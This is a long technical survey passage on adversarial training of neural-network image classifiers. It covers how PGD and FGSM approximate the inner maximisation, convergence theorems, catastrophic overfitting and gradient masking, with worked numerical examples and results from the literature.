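In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora obtain a guarantee that doesn't require random weights by changing the loss that the attack maximises. For two labels, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, which is positive when the network is right. Their attack uses the reflected loss −log(1 + e^m) instead. Both losses rise as the margin falls, so the same perturbation maximises both.

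At a margin of 10, cross-entropy has a slope of only about 0.00005, so ordinary gradient steps barely change the input. The reflected loss has a slope close to 1 there and flattens out only after the attack has succeeded.

In experiments on distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, an ℓ2 attack on an ordinarily trained network produced an error of 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. FGSM produced 23.6% with either loss. This fits the explanation, since FGSM ignores the length of the gradient. For the same reason, PGD with sign steps should gain little from the reflected loss when there are two labels.

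With more than two labels, even the exact maximum of cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. Mianjy and Arora consider an input whose three scores are 3, 2 and 1, with the first label correct, and an attack that can change the scores by at most 0.7078 in ℓ2 norm. Changing them by (−0.501, 0.5, 0) makes the second label win, with a loss of about 0.800. Changing them by (−0.509, 0.47, 0.13) gives a higher loss, about 0.805, but the first label still wins. Raising the third score increases the loss too, but it leaves too little of the allowed change to make the second label win.

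Their theorem covers two-layer networks with two labels and leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. It assumes that some perturbation in an ℓ2 ball fools the network by a sufficient margin. PGD on the reflected loss then finds a perturbation for which the probability of the wrong label is at least half its value under the assumed perturbation, minus an error inversely proportional to the number of steps.

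Reaching half the best attack's probability does not always cause a misclassification. If the best attack gives the wrong label a probability of 90%, the theorem guarantees only that PGD reaches 45%, and the network might still be right. A somewhat stronger inequality in the proof implies that PGD, given enough steps, finds a misclassification whenever the best attack gives the wrong label a probability above about 85%. Mianjy and Arora note that they have no guarantee for attacks that barely succeed, except on linear networks, because PGD might need an unlimited number of steps to find them.

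The margin assumption is another way of requiring near-linearity. A leaky ReLU's slope changes by 1 − α when its input changes sign, and the required margin is proportional to this change times the radius of the ball. When α = 1, the network is linear and the requirement disappears.

For other values the requirement is very demanding. The proof's bound on the gradient limits how far an attack can push the output of a correctly classified input past zero, so an attack on such an input can meet the requirement only if α is greater than 1/2. Common leaky ReLUs have slopes around 0.01. So although the theorem allows trained weights and any number of hidden units, for most networks of this kind it covers only inputs they already misclassify.

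Mianjy and Arora also trained deep residual networks on CIFAR10 with each loss in the inner maximisation, using 16 steps at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts was 48.8% with the reflected loss and 48.9% without it.

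## Whether an approximate maximum is enough for training

Adversarial training uses the inner maximisation only to decide how to change the network's parameters. Finding a perturbation with the highest loss may not be necessary for a good change and, less obviously, may not guarantee one.

### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one input, which is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S. To lower φ, the trainer needs to know how it changes with θ. Danskin's theorem answers this when S is closed and bounded, L is differentiable in θ, and its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. When θ moves in a direction h, φ then changes at the rate

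$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where S*(θ) is the set of all maximisers. If there is only one, φ has a gradient at θ, and it equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that maximiser. The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step.

Mądry and colleagues justify adversarial training with the corollary that a small enough step against the loss gradient at any maximiser lowers φ, provided the gradient is not zero.

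Real networks violate the assumptions. ReLU units have kinks where the loss is not differentiable, PGD may stop at a local maximum or short of one, and there may be several maximisers. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks don't matter in practice because training will almost never land exactly on one. For local maxima, they apply the corollary to a smaller region S′ in which the local maximum is the highest point. The training step then lowers the worst-case loss within S′, but the loss may rise elsewhere in the box.

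*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but points to good results in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version for non-smooth losses, which also needs at least one true maximiser. If the search returns a point that is not a maximiser, the parameter gradient there can be zero, and training then stalls. This happens in the two-ReLU example from the first section if the search ends on the flat stretch, where changing either slope does not affect the loss. The training step then leaves both peaks as high as before.

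### Peaks of equal height

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false even when the search is exact. The corollary's proof takes h to be the gradient at the chosen maximiser and shows that φ rises in that direction. If φ were differentiable, it would then fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions, as |θ| does from θ = 0.

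*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* presents this counterexample. The loss is θδ, where θ is the only parameter and δ lies between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the trainer lowers θ, which raises the worst-case loss. One possible objection is that θ = 0 already minimises the worst-case loss, so no step could have reduced it.

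An example with two parameters avoids this objection. Suppose two perturbations give equally high losses, with parameter gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and that both losses are linear in the parameters. The search returns the perturbation with gradient (1, 2), and the training step subtracts η times that gradient from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. The loss at this perturbation falls by η(1 + 4) = 5η. The loss at the other changes by −η(1 − 4) = 3η, so the worst-case loss rises by 3η. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but does not prevent it. A step of η along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses by η.

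Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. If the returned perturbation has the higher loss by 0.03, the maximiser is unique and the corollary holds. But the worst-case loss falls only if 3η is below 0.03, so η must be below 0.01. Small gaps are likely when an image has many separate maxima with similar losses, as in the 2017 experiments. Cevher reports the same pattern.

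Adversarial training can still work because later steps can correct a bad one. In the example, a bad step makes the neglected peak the higher one. An exact search then finds that peak, and the next step subtracts η(1, −2) from the parameters. After both steps, the parameters have moved by (−2η, 0), and the worst-case loss is 2η below its starting value.

A search that returns one of the two peaks at random, regardless of which is higher, also works in the long run. Its steps average (−η, 0), although the second parameter fluctuates randomly. The expected worst-case loss is above its starting value for the first nine steps, but after 100 steps it is about 68η below that value, compared with 100η below for an exact search. A search that returned the same peak every time would raise the worst-case loss by 3η at every step. At least in this example, a search that often misses the highest peak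 does much less harm than one that always misses the same peak.

The wandering makes training less efficient, because each gradient in the example has length √5, or about 2.2, while their average has length 1. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows the outer minimisation. Switching between maxima could contribute to this.

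A more general argument shows that bad steps need not matter if the loss is convex in the parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a form of Danskin's theorem for this case, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ. A subgradient is the slope of a linear function that touches φ at θ and never rises above it. A small step against a subgradient can raise φ, but it always brings the parameters closer to every point where φ is lower. In the example, a step with η = 0.1 raises the worst-case loss by 0.3 but reduces the distance to the better point (−1, 0) from 1 to 0.92. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so this argument covers only simpler models.

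### Combining several maximisers

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that runs PGD from several starting points and computes the parameter gradient at each resulting perturbation. It averages these gradients, using non-negative weights chosen to make the average as short as possible, then scales the average to length 1 and steps in the opposite direction.

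The weighted average of the gradients in the example, with weights a and 1 − a, is (1, 4a − 2). It is shortest at a = 1/2, where it is (1, 0), so DDi moves along (−1, 0) and lowers both losses. In Cevher's counterexample, the shortest weighted average of the gradients 1 and −1 is zero, which is correct because no step helps. DDi can only use maxima that its PGD runs have found, and each extra run adds computation to training.

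Latorre and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 with smooth units and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch. Robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD early in training, and training was more stable. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the kind people usually train, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The flaw in the corollary is real, but correcting it has not improved training for these networks.

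Raina and colleagues applied DDi to text classifiers. On film reviews, a DDi-trained classifier kept 61.1% accuracy under a word-substitution attack, compared with 26.7% after PGD training. But PGD training with gradients scaled to length 1 reached 64.5% without any mixing. The scaling had made the classifiers so overconfident that the attack could no longer detect which changes helped, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers corrected the confidence. Comparisons of DDi with PGD therefore need to separate the effect of the direction from that of the scaling.

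### Measuring convergence with FOSC

To study how accurate the search has to be, one needs a measure of its accuracy that does not require knowing the true maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current perturbation δ. FOSC is the largest further gain that a linear approximation at this point predicts anywhere in the box:

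$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (\delta' - \delta)\cdot g$$

The term δ·g is fixed, so only δ′·g needs maximising. As with FGSM, its maximum over the box is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g, which gives

$$c(\delta) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta\cdot g = \sum_i \left(\varepsilon|g_i| - \delta_i g_i\right)$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so FOSC is zero only if every coordinate either has zero slope or is already at the edge of its range in the uphill direction. Calculating FOSC takes one gradient, which PGD computes anyway.

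In the linear example from the first section, PGD reached δ = (−0.1, 0) after one step. The gradient there is about (−0.62, 0.31), so FOSC is 0.3 × 0.93 − 0.062, or about 0.22. The loss could still rise by 0.27 from there. At the corner where the loss is highest, FOSC is zero.

FOSC measures whether a first-order method can still make progress, which is not the same as any of the four meanings of "solved". A low FOSC does not mean that the search has found a high loss. In the two-ReLU example, FOSC is zero at the global maximum of 2.0, at the local maximum of 0.8 and on the flat stretch where the loss is zero.

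On an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, attacks with lower FOSC were stronger. Wang and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on the test images and sorted the resulting adversarial examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased, average loss rose and accuracy fell, both roughly linearly.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) later used FOSC to study unstable runs of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. It hypothesises that a high FOSC indicates a rugged loss surface. It argues, for a single input coordinate, that if successive gradients had all pointed the same way, PGD would have reached the edge of the box and FOSC would be zero.

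### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

Wang and colleagues then varied the PGD attack used for training. With 20 steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and FOSC values on the training images clustered closest to zero. Taking 40 steps instead of 10 made little difference with a step size of ε/6, at which 12 steps are enough to cross the whole box.

The final training losses were almost the same for all these settings, so Wang and colleagues consider FOSC a better guide to robustness than the loss. Similar losses do not show that the searches were equally good, because a strong attack on a robust network can produce the same loss as a weak attack on a less robust one.

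FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 (the tenth pass through the data) than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early in training. They tested this by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the share of examples late in training with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. The low values at epoch 10 could also be due to small gradients, since FOSC is proportional to gradient size.

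They turned this into a method called dynamic training, which stops PGD on each image once FOSC falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and decreases steadily to zero by epoch 100. The table shows CIFAR10 accuracy at ε = 8/255. The comparison figures for the wide network are from Mądry and colleagues (2017).

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
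| 8 layers | standard PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8 layers | dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide | standard PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide | dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gains were 2 to 3 points under PGD but less than 1 point under the Carlini-Wagner loss. On MNIST, the gain under 20-step PGD was only 0.65 points. The benefit also shrank when the team trained with ε = 2/255, which they think is because the inner problem is closer to concave in a smaller box. Still, weakening the attack early in training did not reduce robustness in these experiments, so a perturbation can be good enough to train on without being close to the maximum.

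### A convergence theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues also prove that adversarial training converges with an approximate search, if the loss is smooth and strongly concave in the perturbation. Let Φ be the worst-case loss averaged over the training data, and suppose that the search always reaches a FOSC of at most c₀. With a suitable learning rate and enough training steps T,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta^t)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2K_{\theta x}^2\,c_0}{\mu}$$

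Here σ² bounds the variance from sampling batches, Δ is how far Φ starts above its minimum, and K bounds how quickly the gradient of Φ changes. K_θx bounds how quickly the parameter gradient changes as the input changes, and μ is the minimum downward curvature of the loss in the perturbation.

More training shrinks the term with T but not the term with c₀, which comes from the error in the search. Strong concavity means a point with FOSC c₀ lies within √(c₀/μ) of the single maximiser, so the parameter gradient there is wrong by at most K_θx√(c₀/μ). If K_θx = 1, μ = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.01, the remaining term is 0.04, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.2. To halve that length, the search has to reduce FOSC to a quarter of its value.

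Assuming strong concavity removes the difficulty of the search, because it allows only one maximum per image and so rules out both the tied peaks and the many separate maxima found in 2017. The assumption also fails for every ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. The network's scores are piecewise linear in the input and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so within each linear piece the loss is convex in the perturbation and cannot be strongly concave. Wang and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues to justify the assumption, but that work obtains concavity by penalising the attacker for distance, and the box constraint has no such penalty.

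Strong concavity also keeps the worst-case loss φ smooth. When there is a single, sharply curved peak, a small change in θ moves the maximiser only a little, by an amount proportional to 1/μ. The bound K therefore grows without limit as μ approaches zero. With two peaks, φ has a kink at values of θ where they are equally high, even if the network is smooth.

Nor does the theorem explain why weak early attacks help. A larger c₀ only makes the bound worse.

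### Guarantees for very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, need no assumption about the quality of the search. They study the loss at whatever perturbation the attack returns. This loss can be even less regular than φ. It may not even be continuous, because it jumps if a tiny change in the weights sends PGD to a different peak.

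We can treat the attack as an opponent who chooses new perturbed inputs after every training step. Let W* be the weights with the lowest true worst-case loss within a certain distance of the starting weights. On any inputs the attack produces, the loss of W* is at most its worst-case loss. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point, so each of these losses is almost convex in the weights. On a sequence of convex losses, gradient descent does nearly as well on average as any fixed choice of weights, including W*.

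With high probability, training therefore reaches weights whose loss under the training attack is at most τ above the worst-case loss of W*. The theorem covers ReLU networks with H layers whose width is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where R sets how far the weights may move. For R = 1, H = 2 and τ = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10¹¹ units per layer, ignoring constants. Gao and colleagues also prove that wide enough two-layer networks have weights with a low worst-case loss, but the required width can grow exponentially with the number of input coordinates.

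The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. The theorem holds even for an attack that returns every input unchanged, in which case the training is ordinary training and the guarantee does not imply any robustness. For example, one CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. PGD training usually protects against more than its own attack, as later attacks on the released networks showed, but the theorem does not explain this.

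Mianjy and Arora prove convergence for two-layer networks of any width and from any starting weights, with PGD run on their reflected loss. But they assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier could label every training input correctly.

### Exact play that never settles

Even with an exact attack and a linear classifier, alternating between attack and training may never converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a game in which the attacker and the trainer take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. Alternating play can fail to reach the game's unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, even though the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

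A single input feature shows how this can happen. Suppose labels are +1 or −1, the feature averages 0.1 times the label, and ε = 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.3 times the label, so the feature now averages −0.2 times the label. Training on the perturbed data makes the weight negative. The attacker then adds 0.3 times the label, which raises the average to 0.4 times the label, and training makes the weight positive again. At the equilibrium, the weight is zero and the attacker subtracts only 0.1 times the label, so the feature contains no information about the label.

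At zero weight, every perturbation of this feature gives the same loss, as in Cevher's counterexample. How much the cycle matters then depends on the size of the training step. Refitting the classifier completely in each round makes it alternate between two bad classifiers. With small gradient steps on the logistic loss at learning rate η, the weight stays within about 0.2η of zero once it gets there. Adversarial training normally takes small steps, which probably limits such cycles, although Balcan and colleagues also observed non-convergence in their experiments.

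## How training can make the maximiser fail

During adversarial training, the trainer never observes the worst-case loss on an input, only the loss at the perturbation that the attack returned. If φ is the worst-case loss and A is the loss that the attack reaches, then

$$A = \varphi - (\varphi - A)$$

Training lowers A. It can do so by lowering φ, which makes the network more robust, or by widening the gap φ − A, which makes the attack weaker. The gap is constant for a fixed network, but every training step can change it.

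The training step holds the perturbation fixed, so it does not deliberately mislead the attack. The attack can still fail as a side effect. Suppose that an input has one coordinate, that the permitted changes d run from −1 to 1, and that the loss is

$$L(d) = 1 + d - t\,\max(0,\, d - 0.5)$$

where t is the only parameter and starts at 0. FGSM measures the slope at d = 0, which is always 1, and moves to d = 1, where the loss is 2 − 0.5t. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step raises t by 0.05. For the first 20 steps, d = 1 really is the worst perturbation, and the worst-case loss falls from 2 to 1.5. From then on the peak is at d = 0.5, where the loss stays at 1.5 whatever the value of t. Training goes on lowering the loss at d = 1, which reaches 0.5 after 60 steps. The FGSM loss is then below even the loss of 1 on the unperturbed input, although the last 40 steps have made the network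 no more robust. PGD with steps of 0.25 from d = 0 would reach the peak on its second step.

The larger of the CIFAR10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM was more accurate on FGSM images (95.1%) than on unperturbed ones (90.3%), but PGD fooled it on every test image. They attribute this to FGSM producing a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can overfit to.

This network's own gradients were misleading. FGSM perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture reduced its accuracy to 53.7%, far lower than FGSM using its own gradients did. Adding a small random step before the latter attack made almost no difference (95.0% accuracy).

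### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also work for many epochs and then fail within a single one. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured a case in detail. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR10 for 30 epochs with ε = 8/255, and training failed around epoch 23.

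| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

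It equals 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the box, in which case FGSM finds the worst corner. A value near 0 means the gradients are almost perpendicular, so the slopes at the image are of little use for predicting the slopes elsewhere in the box.

Until the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so a single step was solving the inner maximisation about as well as PGD. A researcher who compared the two at epoch 20 would have found good agreement, but it would have disappeared a few epochs later. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that accuracy on unperturbed images stays high through the collapse, so it gives no warning either.

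### Shorter steps and random starts

Wong and colleagues found that a random start helps. The attack begins at a random point in the box, takes a step of 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient there, and clips the result to the box. They suggested this helps because the network trains on more varied perturbations, including points inside the box as well as its corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by training with ten-step PGD and moving every final perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training, so robust training doesn't need perturbations from the interior of the box. They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. In units of ε, a coordinate with a positive slope starts at a random u between −1 and 1 and ends at min(1, u + 1.25). The mean square of that end point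 is about 0.79, so the root-mean-square perturbation per coordinate is about 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so the random start should reduce that error by about a fifth.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. When training was stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35% with the shorter step, 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with a full FGSM step.

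On CIFAR10, however, the random start only raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Perturbation length may not fully explain the improvement. A later method, N-FGSM, draws its noise from a range wider than the box, and *SORA* (2026) describes it as omitting the clipping step. Its perturbations can therefore be longer than those of FGSM, although researchers use it for the same purpose.

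### A single filter

Large networks are hard to inspect, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, at ε = 10/255. Between epochs 5 and 6, one filter turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. This filter and its outgoing weights then grew much larger than the others. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

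A filter like this changes the gradient by switching ReLU units on and off. On a clean image, most of its units are off. A small amount of random noise switches nearly half of them on, and the gradient then depends on a different set of pixels. For example, suppose that the filter feeds 1,000 units with equal outgoing weights. If 20 units are on for the clean image, 500 are on after adding noise, and 10 of these are on in both cases, the cosine between the two gradients is

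$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{20 \times 500}} = 0.1$$

This also helps to explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in a one-layer network with random weights and enough filters and image patches, and their 18-layer network started at 0.85. FGSM fails only after training destroys this alignment. They could not trace the loss of alignment to particular filters in the deep network, so the detailed mechanism is established only for the small one.

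Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to 1 minus the gradient alignment. This changes the network so that FGSM works better on it, whereas PGD training uses a stronger attack. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse at any ε up to 16/255, nor in further runs at 24/255 and 32/255. Because the penalty acts directly on alignment, these results are stronger evidence that alignment matters than the simultaneous drop in the table. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because the penalty requires differentiating the gradient.

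The pattern was less clear on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255, with or without a random start. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, which is the opposite of the result on CIFAR10. These runs took too much compute to repeat with different random seeds, so chance may account for the difference.

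Whether FGSM training collapses on CIFAR10 seems to depend partly on chance. In a control experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), it collapsed with one of three random seeds. With the other two, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.34%, almost the same as the 49.62% for the modified single-step method the paper studies. FGSM can therefore be good enough to train on, but one successful run does not show that the next will succeed.

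### Training with more steps

PGD training suffers from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robustness on test images as training continues. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) associates this decline with multi-step attacks and the abrupt collapse with single-step ones. The two seem to have different causes, since GradAlign prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, but robustness on test images still declined slightly when training continued past 30 epochs.

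Multi-step training can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this with two-step PGD and with "Free" training, which updates the perturbation and the weights at the same time. Both collapsed only at a larger ε than FGSM training did. Adding GradAlign prevented the collapse of two-step PGD, so a loss of alignment probably causes this failure as well. Ten-step PGD training still reached 30.65% robust accuracy at ε = 16/255. *SORA* also describes the collapse as more common in single-step training, but not exclusive to it.

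Extra steps may help because each step recomputes the gradient. A ten-step attack fails only if the gradients are misleading along its whole path, and from most random starts. This is a reason to expect fewer failures, but it doesn't prove that ten steps are enough for every ε and every network.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to the narrow range of directions that a single step can take. The evidence for this is mixed. Predictions on perturbed images of the same class were less consistent under PGD training, which fits the idea that PGD explores more directions. But the perturbations were more alike under PGD than under FGSM, and the paper's explanation is that PGD finds more meaningful directions. The corner experiment does not settle whether the range of directions is the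 cause, because a box has very many corners and PGD can choose among them more freely than FGSM can.

### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is an instance of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attack, so that a network looks robust and is not. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such gradients obfuscated in a 2018 paper on circumventing defences. Masking can take several forms:

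- The gradient may be zero or tiny. This happens where ReLU units are off, or where a very confident network makes cross-entropy almost flat.
- The gradient may change direction so quickly that successive steps undo one another.
- The gradient may be correct at the starting point but lead a large step past the peak, as in the example with the parameter t.

Whether a network's gradients are masked depends on the attack. After catastrophic overfitting, FGSM fails against the network, but PGD can still follow the gradients to an adversarial example for practically every image. Masking also depends on the loss that the attacker maximises, as the attacks on Pang and colleagues' networks showed.

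Many published defences have looked more robust than they were because of masking or weak tests. Croce and Hein re-evaluated most of the defences that were recent at the time. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's summary, they found that robustness had been overestimated for the defences presented as improving on standard PGD training without extra data. Models trained with standard PGD held up far better against the stronger attacks. This is some evidence that their robustness is mostly real, since they had not been trained against those attacks.

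### The MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks

Even so, masking affected the best-known PGD-trained network when the perturbation set changed. Mądry and colleagues trained this MNIST network against the ℓ∞ box with ε = 0.3, then also attacked it with PGD in ℓ2 balls. Its accuracy was still quite good at a radius of 4.5, which they first reported as significant resistance to ℓ2 perturbations. Changes of that size can alter a digit enough to confuse a person, so such high robustness was implausible.

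They had already found a likely cause when they inspected the network's weights. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) from the brightness x of one pixel, so its output is zero unless x exceeds β/α.

Suppose that this threshold is 0.5. In the ℓ∞ box, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, so no permitted change to it affects the network, and the robustness is real. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 4.5, an attacker can turn 20 black pixels fully white, since √20 is about 4.47, and this takes them past the threshold. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD does not brighten it. Random starts hardly help, because a random point in the ball changes a typical pixel by only about 4.5/√784, or 0.16. The same filter can therefore make the network robust to one perturbation set while preventing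 PGD from finding adversarial examples in another.

The team later withdrew the claim. A gradient-free attack that uses only the predicted labels showed that the network was much less robust to ℓ2 perturbations than PGD had suggested, although still more robust than an ordinarily trained one. The threshold filters might also partly explain why Square Attack, which is also gradient-free, did slightly better than PGD in the ℓ∞ box on MNIST but not on CIFAR10.

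Thresholds alone do not explain the network's ℓ∞ robustness. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Training can produce gradient masking even when it uses no attack. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. Half of the time the classifier picked a label at random, and otherwise it sampled one from its own predicted probabilities. It received a reward if the label was correct. On CIFAR10, a six-layer network trained this way had 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD in an ℓ2 ball of radius 7, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture after ordinary supervised training.

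The advantage almost disappeared under other attacks:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| PGD perturbations from a supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The supervised network did better under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, so the attacks probably had different limits on the perturbation. Comparing the two networks under the same attack is therefore more informative, and it suggests masking. Zou and colleagues also conclude that the adversarial regions remain and that the training only makes them harder to find.

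They measured the cosine between the gradients at successive PGD steps. It was about 0.8 on the supervised network and about −0.2 on the other, where PGD therefore tended to reverse part of its previous step. Each step had length 0.3, so 250 mutually perpendicular steps would carry the attack only 0.3 × √250, or about 4.7, from its starting point. Steps that partly cancel would carry it less far. Gradients were also smaller during the attack (about 0.1 compared with 0.6), but this does not shorten the steps, because this version of PGD scales each one to the same length. The unstable gradient directions therefore probably contribute more to PGD's failure.

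Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave higher accuracy than supervised adversarial training, both under the cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack (36.27% compared with 24.87%) and under Square Attack (32.41% compared with 19.55%). Since Square Attack uses no gradients, some of this improvement may be real robustness. But PGD on the combined network left 48.63% accuracy, while PGD perturbations from the adversarially trained supervised network left only 22.56%, which shows that there is masking here too. Attacks designed specifically for these networks might lower the figures further, but Zou and colleagues did not try any.

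Unstable gradients have been presented as an extra layer of defence. An attacker who can train a supervised network on the same data can get past it, so it mainly protects against attackers who use only PGD.

### A trapped optimiser in interpretability research

The same difficulty arises in inner maximisations that don't involve images. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simple parts. For each input, a second network predicts which parts are necessary. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

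To enforce this, an attack searches for the most damaging combination of removals. Each unneeded part has a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it stays, so the perturbation set is again a box, and the attack takes gradient ascent steps and clips the result. Starting a new search for every batch would take a lot of compute, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set of numbers from batch to batch and update it three times on each.

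They warn that training might trap this optimiser in a local extremum, which would make the adversarial loss useless. A persistent attack seems especially vulnerable because it does not restart from a new random point. For evaluation, they use fresh starting values and more steps, and measure the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's output probabilities have not changed.

| Attack steps | KL divergence |
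|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The damage grows almost fiftyfold between 20 and 320 steps, so 20 steps fall far short of the maximum. This does not prove that training trapped the optimiser, because the evaluation attack uses the same numbers for every input in a batch while the training attack does not, and an attack with few steps can miss the maximum even if nothing traps it. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an unrestricted attack could add up many harmless small errors into a large one. Still, evaluating the method with only 20 steps would greatly underestimate the worst case.

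### From a fixed network to a trained one

An adversarial example proves that a network has a weakness, however the network was trained. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, and it is weaker still if training used the same attack, because training may have lowered the loss the attack reaches by making it worse at finding adversarial examples, while leaving those examples in place.

This limits what we can conclude from the exact solvers' results. PGD found most of the vulnerable images on networks trained to minimise a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. PGD's result does not enter that loss, so the training does not reward a network for misleading PGD. PGD's success on these networks is therefore poor evidence about networks trained on its own perturbations. PGD also found most of the vulnerable images on the small PGD-trained network for which the solver settled every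 image, and that result is more relevant.

The theorems about random networks carry over least well, because the collapse of FGSM training shows that gradient alignment can disappear within an epoch.

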